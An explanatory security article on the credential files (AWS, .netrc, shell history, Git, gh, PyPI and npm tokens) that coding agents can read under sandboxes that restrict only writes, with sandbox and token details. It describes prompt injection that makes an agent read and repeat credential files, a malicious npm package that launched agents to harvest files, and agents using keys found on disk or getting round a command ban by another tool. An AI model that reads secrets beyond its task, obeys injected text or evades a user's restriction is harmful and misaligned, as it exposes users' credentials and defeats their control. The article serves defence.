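# Credential files a coding agent can read in a developer's home directory

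## What a sandbox that restricts only writes leaves readable

Command-line tools store passwords, keys and tokens in credential files so that users don't have to enter them again. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) command-line client reads its keys from `~/.aws/credentials`, where `~` is the home directory. The JavaScript package manager npm reads a login token from `~/.npmrc`, and kubectl, which administers clusters of servers, uses `~/.kube/config`. The tools' manuals list these paths. Under the usual settings, a command that a coding agent starts can open all of these files.

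A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's machine. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The model runs in the cloud, and a local program called the harness connects it to the machine. When a developer asks for a fix to a failing test, the harness forwards the request, the model replies with an action such as running the test suite, and the harness carries out the action and returns the output. They repeat this until the job is done. In May 2026, OpenAI described running tests, editing a file and creating a Git branch as typical Codex actions, and said that by default Codex can do everything its user can do.

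macOS and Linux assign rights to a running program based on its user account, and a program that starts another normally passes its account on. If a developer named Maya starts an agent from her terminal, the agent and every command it starts run as Maya.

### Owner-only permissions

Most tools that write a credential file try to protect it with file permissions. An invented listing shows the result:

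```
$ ls -l ~/.aws/credentials
-rw-------  1 maya  staff  116 Mar  3 09:14 /Users/maya/.aws/credentials
```

After the opening dash, the first column has three groups of three characters, which show the rights of the owner, the owner's group and everyone else. Here the owner can read and write the file and nobody else has access, which is mode 0600 in octal notation. If a colleague with an account on the same machine tries to open the file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks the attempt.

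However, the kernel checks which account a program runs under, regardless of which program it is. The AWS client, a text editor, a `cat` command started by an agent and an install script deep in a package's dependencies all run as Maya, so all of them can read the file. Mode 0600 protects the file from other users on a shared university server, but it does very little on a laptop with one human user.

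Freitag, a developer, tested Claude Code in August and October 2025. When he asked it to compare a key file inside the project with one outside it, version 1.0.83 ran the `diff` command without asking him. Version 2.0.22 asked first, which was an improvement, but the command had the same access to his home directory in both versions. Freitag suggests running the agent under a separate account, so that file permissions limit what it can read. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar option for Codex on Windows, where the stronger of two sandbox modes can use dedicated lower-privilege users.

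Claude Code stores its own login credentials in a typical way. It keeps keys and tokens in the macOS Keychain, the operating system's encrypted store, when that is available, and in a file with mode 0600 on Linux.

### How a write-restricting sandbox works

A sandbox adds limits on top of file permissions, and the operating system enforces them on the running command. On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. Codex starts a command through the `sandbox-exec` program with a profile, a list of rules about files and network connections, and the kernel checks what the command does against those rules. On Linux, the usual tool is bubblewrap, which runs the command inside a private view of the system where most of the disk is read-only, the project folder is writable, and the network can be missing altogether. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel filter on the requests a program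 may make. As OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains, child processes inherit the limits, including any Git commands, package managers and test runners the agent starts. The limits apply whatever command the model chose to run, which is their main advantage over a rule that checks a command's text beforehand.

Claude Code and Codex both use a write-restricting sandbox, which limits where commands may write but lets them read almost everything the user can read. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command may write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. It may read any file the user's account can read, except in certain denied directories. Anthropic warns that this includes credential files and that no built-in list excludes them. Codex can read files almost anywhere and write in the workspace, and it has no internet access unless the user turns it on. Vendors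 chose to allow broad reading by default largely because ordinary development tools need files from all over the disk. Users can now change the settings to block access to chosen paths.

The two tools differ more in their network policies. Codex leaves the network off. Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no direct route out and sends their traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against an initially empty list of approved hosts. Codex applies its sandbox by default, while Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, and it does not run on native Windows.

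### Three attempts from a project folder

Suppose Maya starts an agent in `~/code/shop` with the sandbox on and its other settings unchanged. A script in the project tries to create a file in her home directory, read her AWS credentials, and connect to a host she has never approved.

| Attempt | File permissions | Sandbox policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create `~/probe.txt` | Allow: Maya owns the directory | Deny: the path lies outside the project | Fails, typically with "Operation not permitted" on macOS or "Read-only file system" on Linux |
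| Read `~/.aws/credentials` | Allow: Maya owns the file | Allow: reads are open | Succeeds |
| Connect to `files.example.net` | Do not apply | Deny: no approved route | Fails in Codex; in Claude Code it waits for a decision or fails |

A file operation goes through only if both Maya's account permissions and the sandbox policy allow it. The write fails because the sandbox policy blocks it, even though Maya could have created the same file by hand. The read passes both checks, so it is treated like any other read and Maya sees no warning.

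If a script reads a key and prints it, the harness sends that output to the model. The key can therefore leave the machine even when commands have no network access, because the harness runs outside the sandbox and has its own connection to the vendor. The key is then in the session, where the model can act on it, although reaching the vendor's servers does not mean it has been stolen. The script could also write the key to a log file in the project folder, which is writable, and a later commit might publish it.

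The network barrier is weaker than the write barrier in practice, since people have to open it to get work done. Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname that the client supplies and by default does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, in the May 2026 edition of the manual, warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for sending data to an attacker's servers. It adds that domain fronting, which hides the true destination behind an approved name, may reach hosts that nobody approved. These warnings are a better basis for planning than the document's list of benefits, which says that a manipulated agent cannot send data to an attacker's servers. In Claude Code's most permissive mode, which skips permission prompts, unlisted hosts are also open unless a stricter setting is on.

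The developer blog Arrange Act Assert points out that a process that can read credentials and reach the network can do serious damage without write access. A write ban protects the machine by keeping a hostile command from altering shell startup files or planting a program that runs later. It does much less to protect credentials, because a stolen copy works just as well on another computer.

### Built-in file tools and helper processes

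Shell commands are only one way for an agent to reach a file. Claude Code also has built-in tools (Read, Edit, Write, Grep and Glob) that run inside its own process and follow permission rules instead of the sandbox. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a support guide from August 2026, describes both paths and says the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A sandbox setting that blocks reads of `~/.aws` stops `cat` but not the Read tool.

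Claude Code's built-in tools and sandboxed commands can treat the same file differently in one session. According to Anthropic, the built-in tools in Manual mode ask the user before reading outside the project, but a sandboxed `cat` of the same file runs without a prompt if the user has chosen to auto-allow sandboxed commands. In auto mode, where a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user, the built-in tools do not ask either. OpenAI, by contrast, describes Codex's sandbox as covering both built-in file operations and spawned commands.

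Claude Code gives the user's full access to the hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), status-line scripts and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools through a shared protocol) that it starts. In Codex, the permission profile for sandboxed commands doesn't cover MCP servers or approved escalations.

Some ordinary commands also run outside the sandbox. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS the command-line tools for GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform may fail there when they check a server's certificate. Anthropic's remedy is to exclude such tools from the sandbox, so the tools that hold the most valuable logins run with full access and their stored credentials. Claude may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and if a required component such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without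 a sandbox.

### What a readable secret is worth

Whether a leaked file matters depends on what is in it. Here, a secret is stored in plaintext if anyone who can read the file can use the secret, even if the text looks unreadable. For example, some tools store logins in base64, a way of writing data with a limited set of characters, which turns the invented login `maya:s3cret` into `bWF5YTpzM2NyZXQ=`. Anyone can decode this instantly because base64 uses no key. Encryption protects a secret only if whoever reads the file cannot also get the key.

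Many of these secrets are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever presents them. The server does not check which machine or person sent the token unless its operator has added a restriction, such as a list of permitted addresses. With AWS keys, the client uses the secret key to sign each request and sends the signature instead of the key, so someone who intercepts a request does not learn the key. Signing does not protect against a program that reads the credentials file, because that program then has the key and can sign any request.

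The risk also depends on how long the secret works. Modern login systems often issue an access token, which is used to make requests and expires within minutes or hours, and a refresh token, which lasts longer and obtains new access tokens. A thief who steals only the access token has little time to use it. If the refresh token is in the same directory, the access token's short lifetime offers very little protection, because the thief can keep getting new ones until the refresh token expires or someone cancels it. Long-lived credentials, which work for months or until someone revokes them, give a thief the most time, and people tend to forget they created them.

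### How a readable secret comes to harm

A malicious package is the most familiar route. Installing an npm package can run a script from that package, and if an agent installs it, the script runs as a sandboxed command with the usual open read access. The install also needs the network, so the developer has to give approval, typically for a host in Claude Code or for the command in Codex. The package's code therefore often runs with both read access and a way to send data out. A malicious package can also start an agent. Freitag recounts that in August 2025, someone replaced the popular npm package nx with a version whose install script started Claude Code, or a rival agent, and told it to list the text and configuration files on the disk. The script then sent out the data it had collected.

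Prompt injection requires no hostile program. An attacker places instructions in a file, web page or tool result that the agent will read, and the model may follow them as though they came from the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) highlights this risk when describing how much of a developer's files Claude Code can access. As a partial defense, OpenAI has Codex's web search use a stored index of pages by default, so fewer live pages reach the model, but it still advises treating the results as untrusted. Injected text can expose credentials by getting the agent to read a credential file and repeat its contents, which the sandbox already permits.

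The remaining route involves no attacker. An agent that lacks the access to finish a task may find a working key on the disk and use it, although the user never meant the agent to have it. Freitag saw similar but harmless behaviour when he forbade Claude Code to use the `touch` command and it created the file with its Write tool instead. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional reviewer, a second agent that judges requests for approval and checks for "credential probing". But the reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, and reading `~/.aws/credentials` inside a sandbox that restricts only writes does not. The reviewer can first object when the agent asks for the network access it needs to use the key.

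## Shell history and .netrc: the oldest files

People began keeping passwords in their home directories when one computer served a whole department. In the early 1980s, a machine running Berkeley Unix, the University of California's version of the operating system, could have dozens of people logged in at once, with their home directories on the same disk. The obvious danger was that a colleague or student would open someone else's files. Software was a smaller worry because most of it came with the system or from people the users knew. Owner-only permissions were enough under those assumptions, and `.netrc` and the shell's history file still rely on those permissions.

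### .netrc

Berkeley's `ftp` program, which copied files between computers, needed a user name and password for each server. Users could write their logins in `~/.netrc`, and `ftp` would then log in by itself. Here is an invented entry:

```
machine files.example.edu
login maya
password plum-harbor-42
```

The `machine` line names the server, and the other two lines give the login for it. The entry also works on one line. A file can have many entries, and the last can begin with `default` instead of `machine` and a server name, so that it matches every server the earlier entries leave out. People usually used `default` for anonymous FTP, where visitors logged in as "anonymous" and typed an email address as the password.

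The passwords in .netrc are in plaintext. curl, whose library many programs use for downloads, applies an entry to a host regardless of protocol or port, so a password that Maya saved for file transfers can also go to a web server at the same address.

The early tools protected `.netrc` by refusing to use it when its permissions were too loose. According to GNU's *The .netrc file*, `ftp` stops the automatic login if the file has a password for any user other than anonymous and anybody else can read it. An older Unix manual page, *netrc(4)*, states that the file must have mode 600 and belong to the user or to root, the administrator account. Python's standard module for reading the file has made a similar check since version 3.4. According to Python's *netrc*, the module raises an error if the file contains passwords and either belongs to another user or can be accessed by one. The module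 skips this check if a program supplies a path instead of letting the module find the file in the home directory.

None of these checks stops a command that an agent starts, since it runs as Maya.

Few people still use FTP, but the file has found new uses. Weights & Biases, a service for tracking machine-learning experiments, has long had its login command write an API key there, and developers use the file to reach private code servers. Such a key or password typically works until its owner changes it. Several current tools look for the file on their own:

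| Tool | Reads `.netrc` unasked? | Checks who else can read it? |
|---|---|---|
| ftp | Yes | Yes |
| curl | No, the user must add an option such as `--netrc` | No |
| Git | Yes, through curl's library | No |
| Requests, a Python library for web requests | Yes, if the program gives no login | No |
| The `go` command of the Go language | Yes, unless the `GOAUTH` setting is changed | No |

curl itself is the cautious one here. curl's *netrc* describes the feature as something the user has to ask for, and programs that build on curl's library must also switch it on. Go does the opposite: a test in Go's source code confirms that an empty `GOAUTH` setting means using `.netrc`.

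If a program gives no login, the Python library Requests looks up the server in `.netrc` and sends whatever it finds. According to Requests' *Authentication*, an entry in the file also overrides an authentication header that the programmer set by hand. Requests uses the `default` entry too, so if Maya ever put a real password there, a Python script using the library could send it to any server that has no entry of its own. Because Requests finds the file itself and passes the path to Python's `netrc` module, the module's permission check doesn't run. In June 2025, the maintainers of Requests fixed a flaw that let a specially written web address make the library send a login from `.netrc` to the wrong server. The Python installer pip builds on Requests and reads the file too.

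A script run by a coding agent can use a login from `.netrc` even if neither the script nor the command that started it mentions the file. A person reviewing the command would see only a request to a web address.

Git can read logins from `.netrc`, though its developers had largely forgotten this. In February 2025, Georg (2025) reported in *git-http-push authentication fails using netrc-file since v2.46* that pushes using a `.netrc` login had stopped working for one older type of server. brian m. carlson, whose change had caused the bug, replied that the project had "absolutely zero tests or documentation" for the feature. carlson wrote a fix and suggested either supporting the feature properly or removing it, since a credential helper (a program that fetches a secret from another store for a tool) could do the same job. Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, was open to removal. The fix was merged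 in *Merge branch 'bc/http-push-auth-netrc-fix'*, which kept the feature working. Git also has its own credential files, separate from `.netrc`.

### Where shells keep their history

A shell is the program that reads the commands a person types in a terminal. Most shells save those commands so that the user can find and repeat them later. Berkeley's C shell could already do this, and the four shells that developers use most today differ mainly in how much they keep:

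| Shell | History file | When it writes | Commands kept by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| bash | `~/.bash_history` | When the session ends | 500, or 2,000 lines with the starter settings on Debian and Ubuntu |
| zsh | None until a setting names one; macOS sets `~/.zsh_history` | When the session ends | 1,000 on macOS |
| fish | `~/.local/share/fish/fish_history` | As the session goes on | 262,144 different commands |
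| PowerShell | `ConsoleHost_history.txt`, in the data folder of its PSReadLine module | After each command | 4,096 for recall |

These limits decide how long a carelessly typed line stays on the disk. At fifty commands a day, zsh on a Mac drops a line after about three weeks, while fish keeps it for more than fourteen years. Popular add-ons raise the limits, and Oh My Zsh, a collection of zsh settings, saves 10,000 commands.

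bash, zsh and fish create their history files with owner-only permissions. In the days of shared machines, the greater worry was the list of running programs, where other users could see a command's arguments while it ran. Manuals therefore advised against putting a password on the command line. That advice is still good, although on a single-user laptop the copy in the history file matters more, because it remains after the command has finished.

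### How a secret gets into shell history

Three invented commands cover the common cases:

```
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer 7f3a-invented-c210" https://api.example.com/v1/orders
mysql -h db.example.com -u maya -pplum-harbor-42 shop
export PAYMENTS_API_KEY=inv_8e20b7
```

The `curl` command sends a bearer token in a request header, usually because someone testing a web service has copied the example from its documentation. The `mysql` command gives a database password as an argument. If Maya had typed `-p` alone, the program would have prompted her for the password, which would have stayed out of her shell history. The `export` line puts a key in an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. Many quick-start guides recommend this because it keeps the key out of the code. The variable disappears when Maya closes the window, but the line that set it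 goes into her history. People also type passwords before the prompt appears, and the shell then saves them as commands.

In `.netrc`, the password follows the word `password`, so a program can find it easily. Shell history has no such format, so a scanner has to recognize a secret from its shape or from the words around it. It can easily identify a cloud key with a standard prefix, but a password like `plum-harbor-42` looks like ordinary text. The lack of a format gives some protection against crude theft but very little against a language model, which can recognize that `-p` in a `mysql` command is followed by a password.

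Secrets also end up in shell history without anyone deciding to store them there, whereas someone who runs a login command at least knows that the tool must save something. Maya may have forgotten by the evening that she tested that token, so she is unlikely to think of it when she reviews her credentials. The secret can be anything from a throwaway test key to the administrator password of a production database, and it works for as long as its issuer allows.

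Backups also include shell history, Apple's Terminal keeps additional history files for individual windows in `~/.zsh_sessions`, and some developers install tools that copy their history to all their computers. A deleted line can reappear, because an open bash window holds its commands in memory and writes them to the history file when it closes. Only changing the password or revoking the token makes every copy of the secret useless.

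### Keeping secrets out of history

The oldest way to keep a command out of shell history is to start it with a space. fish does not save such commands. Neither does bash if `HISTCONTROL` includes `ignorespace`, which is effectively the default on Debian and Ubuntu. The equivalent zsh option, `HIST_IGNORE_SPACE`, is off by default, including on macOS, but Oh My Zsh turns it on. Users must remember to type the space, and commands pasted from web pages rarely start with one.

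PowerShell's PSReadLine module automatically keeps a command out of the history file if its text contains a word such as `password`, `asplaintext`, `token`, `apikey` or `secret`, though the command can still be recalled in the open session. This catches many real mistakes, but it would miss the PowerShell versions of all three of Maya's commands. The request header contains none of the words, the `mysql` command has only `-p`, and `API_KEY` has an underscore that `apikey` lacks.

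Good counts of the secrets in shell history are hard to find, apart from what malware collected from developers' machines in 2025 and 2026. *Secrets Are the Real Payload* (Trent, 2026) lists shell history among the places where tokens for AI tools end up, but gives no number. The closest figure comes from GitGuardian, which sells secret detection. It analyzed a sample of developer machines and found an average of 150 secrets on each, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* Private keys made up 38% of the unique secrets. The article warns against applying the average to all developers and gives no separate count for shell history, but it reports that many of the secrets were in the history files of coding agents, which contain prompts, tool calls and debug output.

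### The approved commands that Claude Code saves

Shells normally record only what a person types in an interactive session, so the commands an agent runs do not reach `.bash_history` or its equivalents. The agent keeps its own records, which in Claude Code include a list of commands the user has permanently approved. Secrets have accumulated in that list much as they do in shell history.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, gives a typical case. A developer asks Claude Code to check a test database. The agent proposes a command that includes the password, which it has taken from the project's configuration, and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder. Sometimes the rule is a general pattern such as `npm test *`. Sometimes it is the exact command, as in this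 invented example:

```
"allow": ["Bash(PGPASSWORD=plum-harbor-42 psql -h db.example.com shop)"]
```

Here the developer never typed the password. The saved rule lasts across sessions, and the file has no automatic limit like the 500 commands in bash history.

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro published a study of how often such files end up in public. It searched public GitHub code from November 1 to 3 and found 104,185 copies of the file. It counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), an AI reviewer also had to agree. By this standard 1,122 files, about 1.1%, held at least one secret, with 1,379 different secrets in total.

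IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存* (2026) breaks that number down. Database passwords were the largest group, with 379. There were also 122 service keys and 103 account tokens for Supabase, a hosted database service. Smaller groups included 23 AWS keys, 42 tokens for npm, GitHub or GitLab, and 43 SSH logins for public servers. The owners included 63 organizations. One file contained the owner password for a medical-records database.

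Deleting the file did not remove its secrets from the repository, because Git keeps old versions. The researchers found another 734 secrets that appeared only in those versions. Including shared settings files and saved agent transcripts, they found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Half of the repositories with a secret in the current file had exposed it for at least 217 days.

Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, so some have surely expired. One organization it notified confirmed that its key still worked. Apiiro sells security products and benefits from reporting a large number, but its counting rule is fairly strict because it leaves out passwords for servers on private networks. The search could not reach private repositories or files that never left a developer's laptop, so the 1.1% describes people who published the file, and the rate on ordinary machines could be higher or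 lower.

Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The more commands a developer permanently approves, the more likely it is that one of them contains a password.

Earlier work had similar findings. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) warned in February that developers were pushing the folders of several AI assistants to public repositories. In April, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) described a scan by the security company Lakera of about 46,500 npm packages. The settings file was in 428 of them, and 33 of those files, or one in 13, contained credentials. That is far above Apiiro's rate, though the sample is small and the two companies may have counted differently. UpGuard, which studied the permissions in 18,470 Claude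 settings files from GitHub, described such files as free of credentials, but at Apiiro's rate about 200 of them would have held at least one.

To keep the file private, Claude Code adds its name to the user's global Git ignore list when it first writes the file in a repository, so Git on that computer leaves it out of commits. However, the list isn't shared with the project, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already committed. Apiiro also found that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the cases arose when "the files were manually created and checked in", according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, although a co-author line shows only that Claude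 took part in a commit, and the user may have told it to commit everything.

Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code writes the full approved command to a project file by default. It reproduced the behavior with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that the program around the model causes it. Users had been reporting the problem to Anthropic since August 2025, and TechSpot writes that the reports closed automatically after 60 days without activity. Cherny said in November that his team was considering a built-in secret scan, but gave no date. A scan would help, but two common scanners that Apiiro ran on the 1,122 files missed many of them. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Both missed the same 215, largely because a password inside a command looks like any other word.

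Until Anthropic changes how the rules are saved, developers can put the password in an environment variable and have the agent refer to it by name, so that the saved rule contains `$DB_URL` instead of the secret. They can also approve a pattern instead of an exact command, but a rule that allows every `psql` command also allows the ones that delete data.

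## Git credential stores and the npm and PyPI tokens

Developers save their Git and package registry logins on purpose, unlike the secrets that get into shell history by accident. These logins are also more powerful than most secrets in a history file. Someone with a Git login can change source code that a whole team relies on. Someone with a login for npm or the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which Python's installer downloads packages, can put new code on the computers of people the developer has never met.

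### Git's store and its cache

Git on its own remembers no passwords. When a server asks for a login over HTTPS, Git prompts the user, uses the answer and forgets it. Users who find that tiresome can configure a credential helper, and Git comes with two simple ones, `store` and `cache`. This command turns on `store`:

```
git config --global credential.helper store
```

The next time Maya pushes code, Git prompts her as usual. If the server accepts her login, the helper writes it to `~/.git-credentials` as a web address, with the user name and the secret in front of the server's name:

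```
https://maya:inv-4c81e0d2@git.example.com
https://maya-k:inv-77b0a9f3@github.com
```

Each login is stored on one line. By default the line leaves out the repository's path, so the login works for every repository Maya can reach on that server. It stays in the file until a server rejects it or Maya deletes it.

The helper gives the file owner-only permissions. Git's developers warn in the manual that these permissions are the only protection for the passwords, which are stored unencrypted and kept indefinitely. Jeff King, who wrote the helper, called the approach potentially "terribly insecure, of course" in the Git commit message that introduced it, and compared it to `.netrc`. He thought the helper was more convenient, since users have to fill in `.netrc` by hand, while the helper saves a login after asking for it once. As a result, someone who typed the command two years ago may not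 know that the file exists.

The manual suggests `git-credential-cache` to anyone who finds this unacceptable. That helper keeps the login in a background process's memory, so there is no file for a sandboxed command to open, and drops it after 15 minutes unless the user sets a longer time. Until then, other programs running as Maya can get the login from the background process, and so can a sandboxed command unless the sandbox blocks connections to local processes. Maya also has to log in again several times a day, which is probably why people choose `store` on servers and other machines where they rarely sit at the keyboard.

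### GitHub CLI's hosts.yml

Many developers who keep their code on GitHub log in through its command-line tool, `gh`, which can also serve as Git's credential helper. `gh auth login` opens a browser, the user approves the login there, and `gh` receives a token. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool then saves the token in the operating system's credential store. If it finds no such store, or the store fails, it writes the token to a plaintext file, normally `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`:

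```
github.com:
    users:
        maya-k:
            oauth_token: inv_51d0c7e8
    git_protocol: https
    oauth_token: inv_51d0c7e8
    user: maya-k
```

On a machine with a working keychain the file still exists, but without the `oauth_token` lines.

The fallback mostly affects Linux machines without a desktop, such as servers and containers, because the desktop usually provides the credential store. On these machines, `gh` saves the login in a plain-text file and prints a short notice. If a developer moves a coding agent to a container or a rented server to keep it away from their laptop, a login made there is therefore likely to end up in a readable file. Users can also choose the file with `--insecure-storage`. Until 2023 `gh` wrote every token there, so an old login may still be in it. `gh auth status` shows where the current token is stored.

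A keychain solves only part of the problem here, because `gh` will print its token for any program that runs it under Maya's account.

### What each kind of GitHub token can do

GitHub stopped accepting account passwords for Git over HTTPS in August 2021, so the secret in `~/.git-credentials` or `hosts.yml` is almost always a token. The damage a leak can do depends on the type of token.

| Token | What it reaches | How long it works |
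|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Every repository the user can reach, within broad permissions called scopes | Until revoked, unless the user set an end date |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Chosen repositories of one person or organization, with separate read and write permissions | Usually until a set date |
| OAuth token from `gh auth login` | Every repository the user can reach, within scopes | Until revoked, or eight hours at a time if the user opts in to expiry |

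A classic token is a long string that a user creates on GitHub's website. Its main scope, `repo`, allows reading and writing code in all of the user's repositories, including private ones, and users cannot limit it to one project. GitHub added the option to set an expiration date in July 2021 (GitHub, 2021). It also revokes tokens that go unused for a year, but this doesn't affect tokens that developers use every day.

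Fine-grained tokens came later, to limit that breadth. Suppose Maya's employer has 200 private repositories and she wants her agent to push branches to one of them, `shop`. She can create a token that covers only `shop`, lets its holder write code and open pull requests, and expires after 30 days. Anyone who steals it can access one repository for at most a month. With a classic token, the thief could copy any of the 200 repositories that Maya can open.

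Fine-grained tokens, however, work poorly with the tools. GitHub warns in the `gh` manual that logging in with one can cause confusing behavior when the user works with repositories the token doesn't cover, and recommends putting the token in the environment variable `GH_TOKEN` instead. People who want that variable set in every terminal window tend to put it in a shell startup file such as `~/.zshrc`. This stores the token in plaintext again, though it grants much less access.

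An app receives an OAuth token when the user approves the app in the browser. The token lets the app act for the user within the scopes it requested. For `gh` these always include `repo`, `read:org` (reading organization membership) and `gist` (writing the short text snippets that GitHub hosts). GitHub's *gh auth refresh* states that the user cannot remove these three. So a developer who installed `gh` only to read bug reports has a credential that can write to every repository she can, and a coding agent that uses `gh` has it too.

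The lifetime of these tokens has only recently begun to change. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) let OAuth app developers opt in to access tokens that last eight hours, with a refresh token that lasts six months, and made this the default for new apps. `gh` added expiring tokens in version 2.103.0 on October 21. They are a preview that users have to request with `gh auth login --expiring`, according to GitHub's release notes as reproduced in Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Other users still get a token with no expiration date.

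Expiry gives little protection if `hosts.yml` leaks, because `gh` keeps the refresh token in the same file as the access token. But each renewal replaces the refresh token, so if a thief renews first, Maya's copy should stop working. An unexpected request to log in again would be a sign of the theft.

### What a publishing token unlocks

A stolen Git login mostly harms the people who own the repositories, but a stolen publishing token can also harm anyone who installs the package.

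Suppose Maya maintains `date-tidy`, an invented Python package with 40,000 downloads a week. Anyone who copies her PyPI token can upload a new version with a few lines of malicious code added. Python's installer, pip, takes the newest version unless the user has specified a particular one, so the next people to install `date-tidy` would get the thief's code. PyPI (2025) reported that it handled 66% of the year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. In four hours, `date-tidy` would be downloaded about 950 times, often by automated build servers with credentials of their own. The exposure would last longer than the handling time because somebody first has to notice the bad version and report it.

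Few of those 950 downloads would come from people who chose `date-tidy`. Most packages rely on other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, so even small and obscure packages are worth attacking. In its July 2026 overview of recent attacks, GitHub describes a repeating pattern in which the attacker's code collects credentials on each machine it reaches and uses them to publish more infected packages. Worms repeatedly spread this way with stolen tokens in 2025 and 2026.

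npm has since closed the fastest route, the install script. Version 12, released in July 2026, runs these scripts only if the user has allowed them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. A malicious package now usually has to wait until a program loads it. For a developer with a coding agent that may not take long, since agents commonly install a package and run the tests straight afterwards.

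### .pypirc

Python developers upload packages with tools such as Twine, which look for a login in `~/.pypirc`. This is an invented entry:

```
[pypi]
username = __token__
password = pypi-invented-93fe07
```

The heading is the registry's name. Everyone uses the same user name, `__token__`, which indicates to PyPI that the password field contains an API token. A file can have more sections for other registries, including a company's private one, each with its own address and login.

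People normally write `~/.pypirc` by hand, so no program sets its permissions, and on many systems a new text file is readable by every account on the machine. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The .pypirc file* therefore tells users to run `chmod 600` on it, and warns that it stores the password in plain text. The guide recommends keyring, which Twine installs and which saves the token in the operating system's credential store. In *When you create an API token, provide instructions for storing it*, however, a developer who posts as alexwlchan complained that PyPI's page for creating tokens tells users to paste the token into `~/.pypirc`, where it is stored in plain text.

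When PyPI introduced API tokens in 2019, Durbin (2019) explained in *PyPI now supports uploading via API token* that a user could create one for all of their projects or for a single project. Both kinds can only upload, so a thief cannot use one to log in, delete the project or its old releases, or change who maintains it. These limits protect the maintainer's control of the project and make cleanup much easier. They do little for the people who install it, since an attacker can reach them by uploading a malicious release.

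Developers keep using account-wide tokens for practical reasons. PyPI cannot issue a token for a project that does not exist yet, so a developer who publishes a first release by hand needs an account-wide token, which is easy to leave in the file afterwards. In the forum thread *Create a Project-Scoped PYPI Token via an API?*, a maintainer of 35 projects said they used one token for all of them, which they knew was "not ideal", because they did not want to click through PyPI's website 35 times.

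Ordinary PyPI tokens don't expire, and PyPI's documentation says a thief can use one until the legitimate user notices and revokes it. Occasionally PyPI revokes a token before the user does. After the npm worm of 2025, it found some PyPI tokens exposed in compromised repositories and revoked them, although it had no evidence of misuse.

Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, so someone with a stolen token can no longer add files to a release from years ago. Installing an exact version of a package protects users from a malicious new version, but it would not always have protected them from a malicious file added to the old one. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known case of this attack, and says the only reason was that attackers had not realized it was possible. The maintainers had hesitated to make the change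 because some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. They checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had done so for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

### .npmrc

npm keeps its settings in files named `.npmrc`, and a login is one of the settings:

```
//registry.npmjs.org/:_authToken=npm_invented7c20
```

The line begins with the registry's address, and npm sends the token only to that address. `_authToken` is a bearer token, so the line needs no user name.

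npm reads four such files, of which two matter here. The user's file, `~/.npmrc`, applies to everything Maya does, and `npm login` writes to it. A project's file sits in the project folder and overrides the user's file where the two conflict. Teams often commit it to the repository because it contains harmless shared settings, such as the address of the company's registry. A token in it then goes to everyone who can read the repository. A token there is also within reach of a coding agent even if the agent has no access to the home directory, since the project folder is where it works.

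To avoid this, teams write the name of an environment variable where the token would be:

```
//registry.npmjs.org/:_authToken=${NPM_TOKEN}
```

npm fills in the value when it runs, and the file itself contains no secret. The token still has to come from somewhere. On a build server, the service provides it. On a laptop it tends to come from an `export` line in a startup file, and a command the agent runs could then get the token without opening any credential file.

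Expanding variables in a project's file is risky because whoever writes the file picks both the registry's address and the variable. A hostile repository could in principle make the installer send one of the user's secrets to the attacker's server. pnpm, a popular alternative to npm, has limited expansion since version 11.5.3. pnpm's *Authentication Settings* says variables belong in the user's own files, and tells teams that have committed a line that uses one to move it out of the project. `pnpm login` writes to `auth.ini` in pnpm's configuration folder, and pnpm reads `~/.npmrc` as a fallback. A developer who has used both tools may have tokens in both files.

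### How npm shortened its tokens

Until late 2025, a stolen `~/.npmrc` was often enough to take over a package, because `npm login` saved a long-lived token, now called "classic", in that file. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) described these tokens as high-risk because they gave broad access to the account without detailed permissions. GitHub, which owns npm, decided to abolish them after attackers used stolen tokens to spread malware from package to package.

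GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (September 2025) proposed that maintainers publish only from their own machines with two-factor authentication, with granular tokens that last seven days, or through trusted publishing, which needs no stored token. Granular tokens are npm's equivalent of GitHub's fine-grained tokens and can be limited to selected packages. The rule that took effect on October 13 was less strict. According to heise online's *After major attack*, new granular tokens last seven days by default, down from 30, but users can choose up to 90.

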